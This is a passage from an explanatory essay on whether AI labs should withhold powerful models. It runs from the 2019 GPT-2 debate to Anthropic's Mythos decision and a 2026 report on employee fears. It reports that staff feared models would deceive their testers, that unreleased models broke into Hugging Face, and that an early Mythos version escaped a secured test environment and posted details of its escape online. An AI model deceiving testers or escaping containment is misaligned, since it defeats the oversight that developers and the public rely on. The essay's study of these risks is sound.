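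The 2019 debate made it acceptable for a laboratory to hold a model back, but it did not produce an agreed test for when a laboratory should do so, or settle who should apply one. Jack Clark, who had publicly defended OpenAI's decision, went on to co-found Anthropic, and by 2026 sharing a model with selected partners was much better organised. But The Decoder argues that the industry had meanwhile dropped the idea of withholding models and relied on testing them and adding safeguards before release. Companies had also written policies that were supposed to settle such questions in advance, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. Anthropic had to improvise its decision, as OpenAI had seven years earlier, and the government also had to improvise in June.

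### Models that may stay inside

According to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

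The article's sources are anonymous and it gives no number for "many", so it cannot show how common these doubts are. Unlike the worry behind GPT-2 and Mythos, the employees' main fear was that the models would deceive their testers and get out of control, whoever the users were. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Withholding a model offers little protection against that, because the company's own staff still run it. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely in February, it set aside 24 hours, for the first time, to check whether a model might damage the company's own systems. During internal use, an early version broke out of a secured test environment and posted details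 of its escape on public websites.
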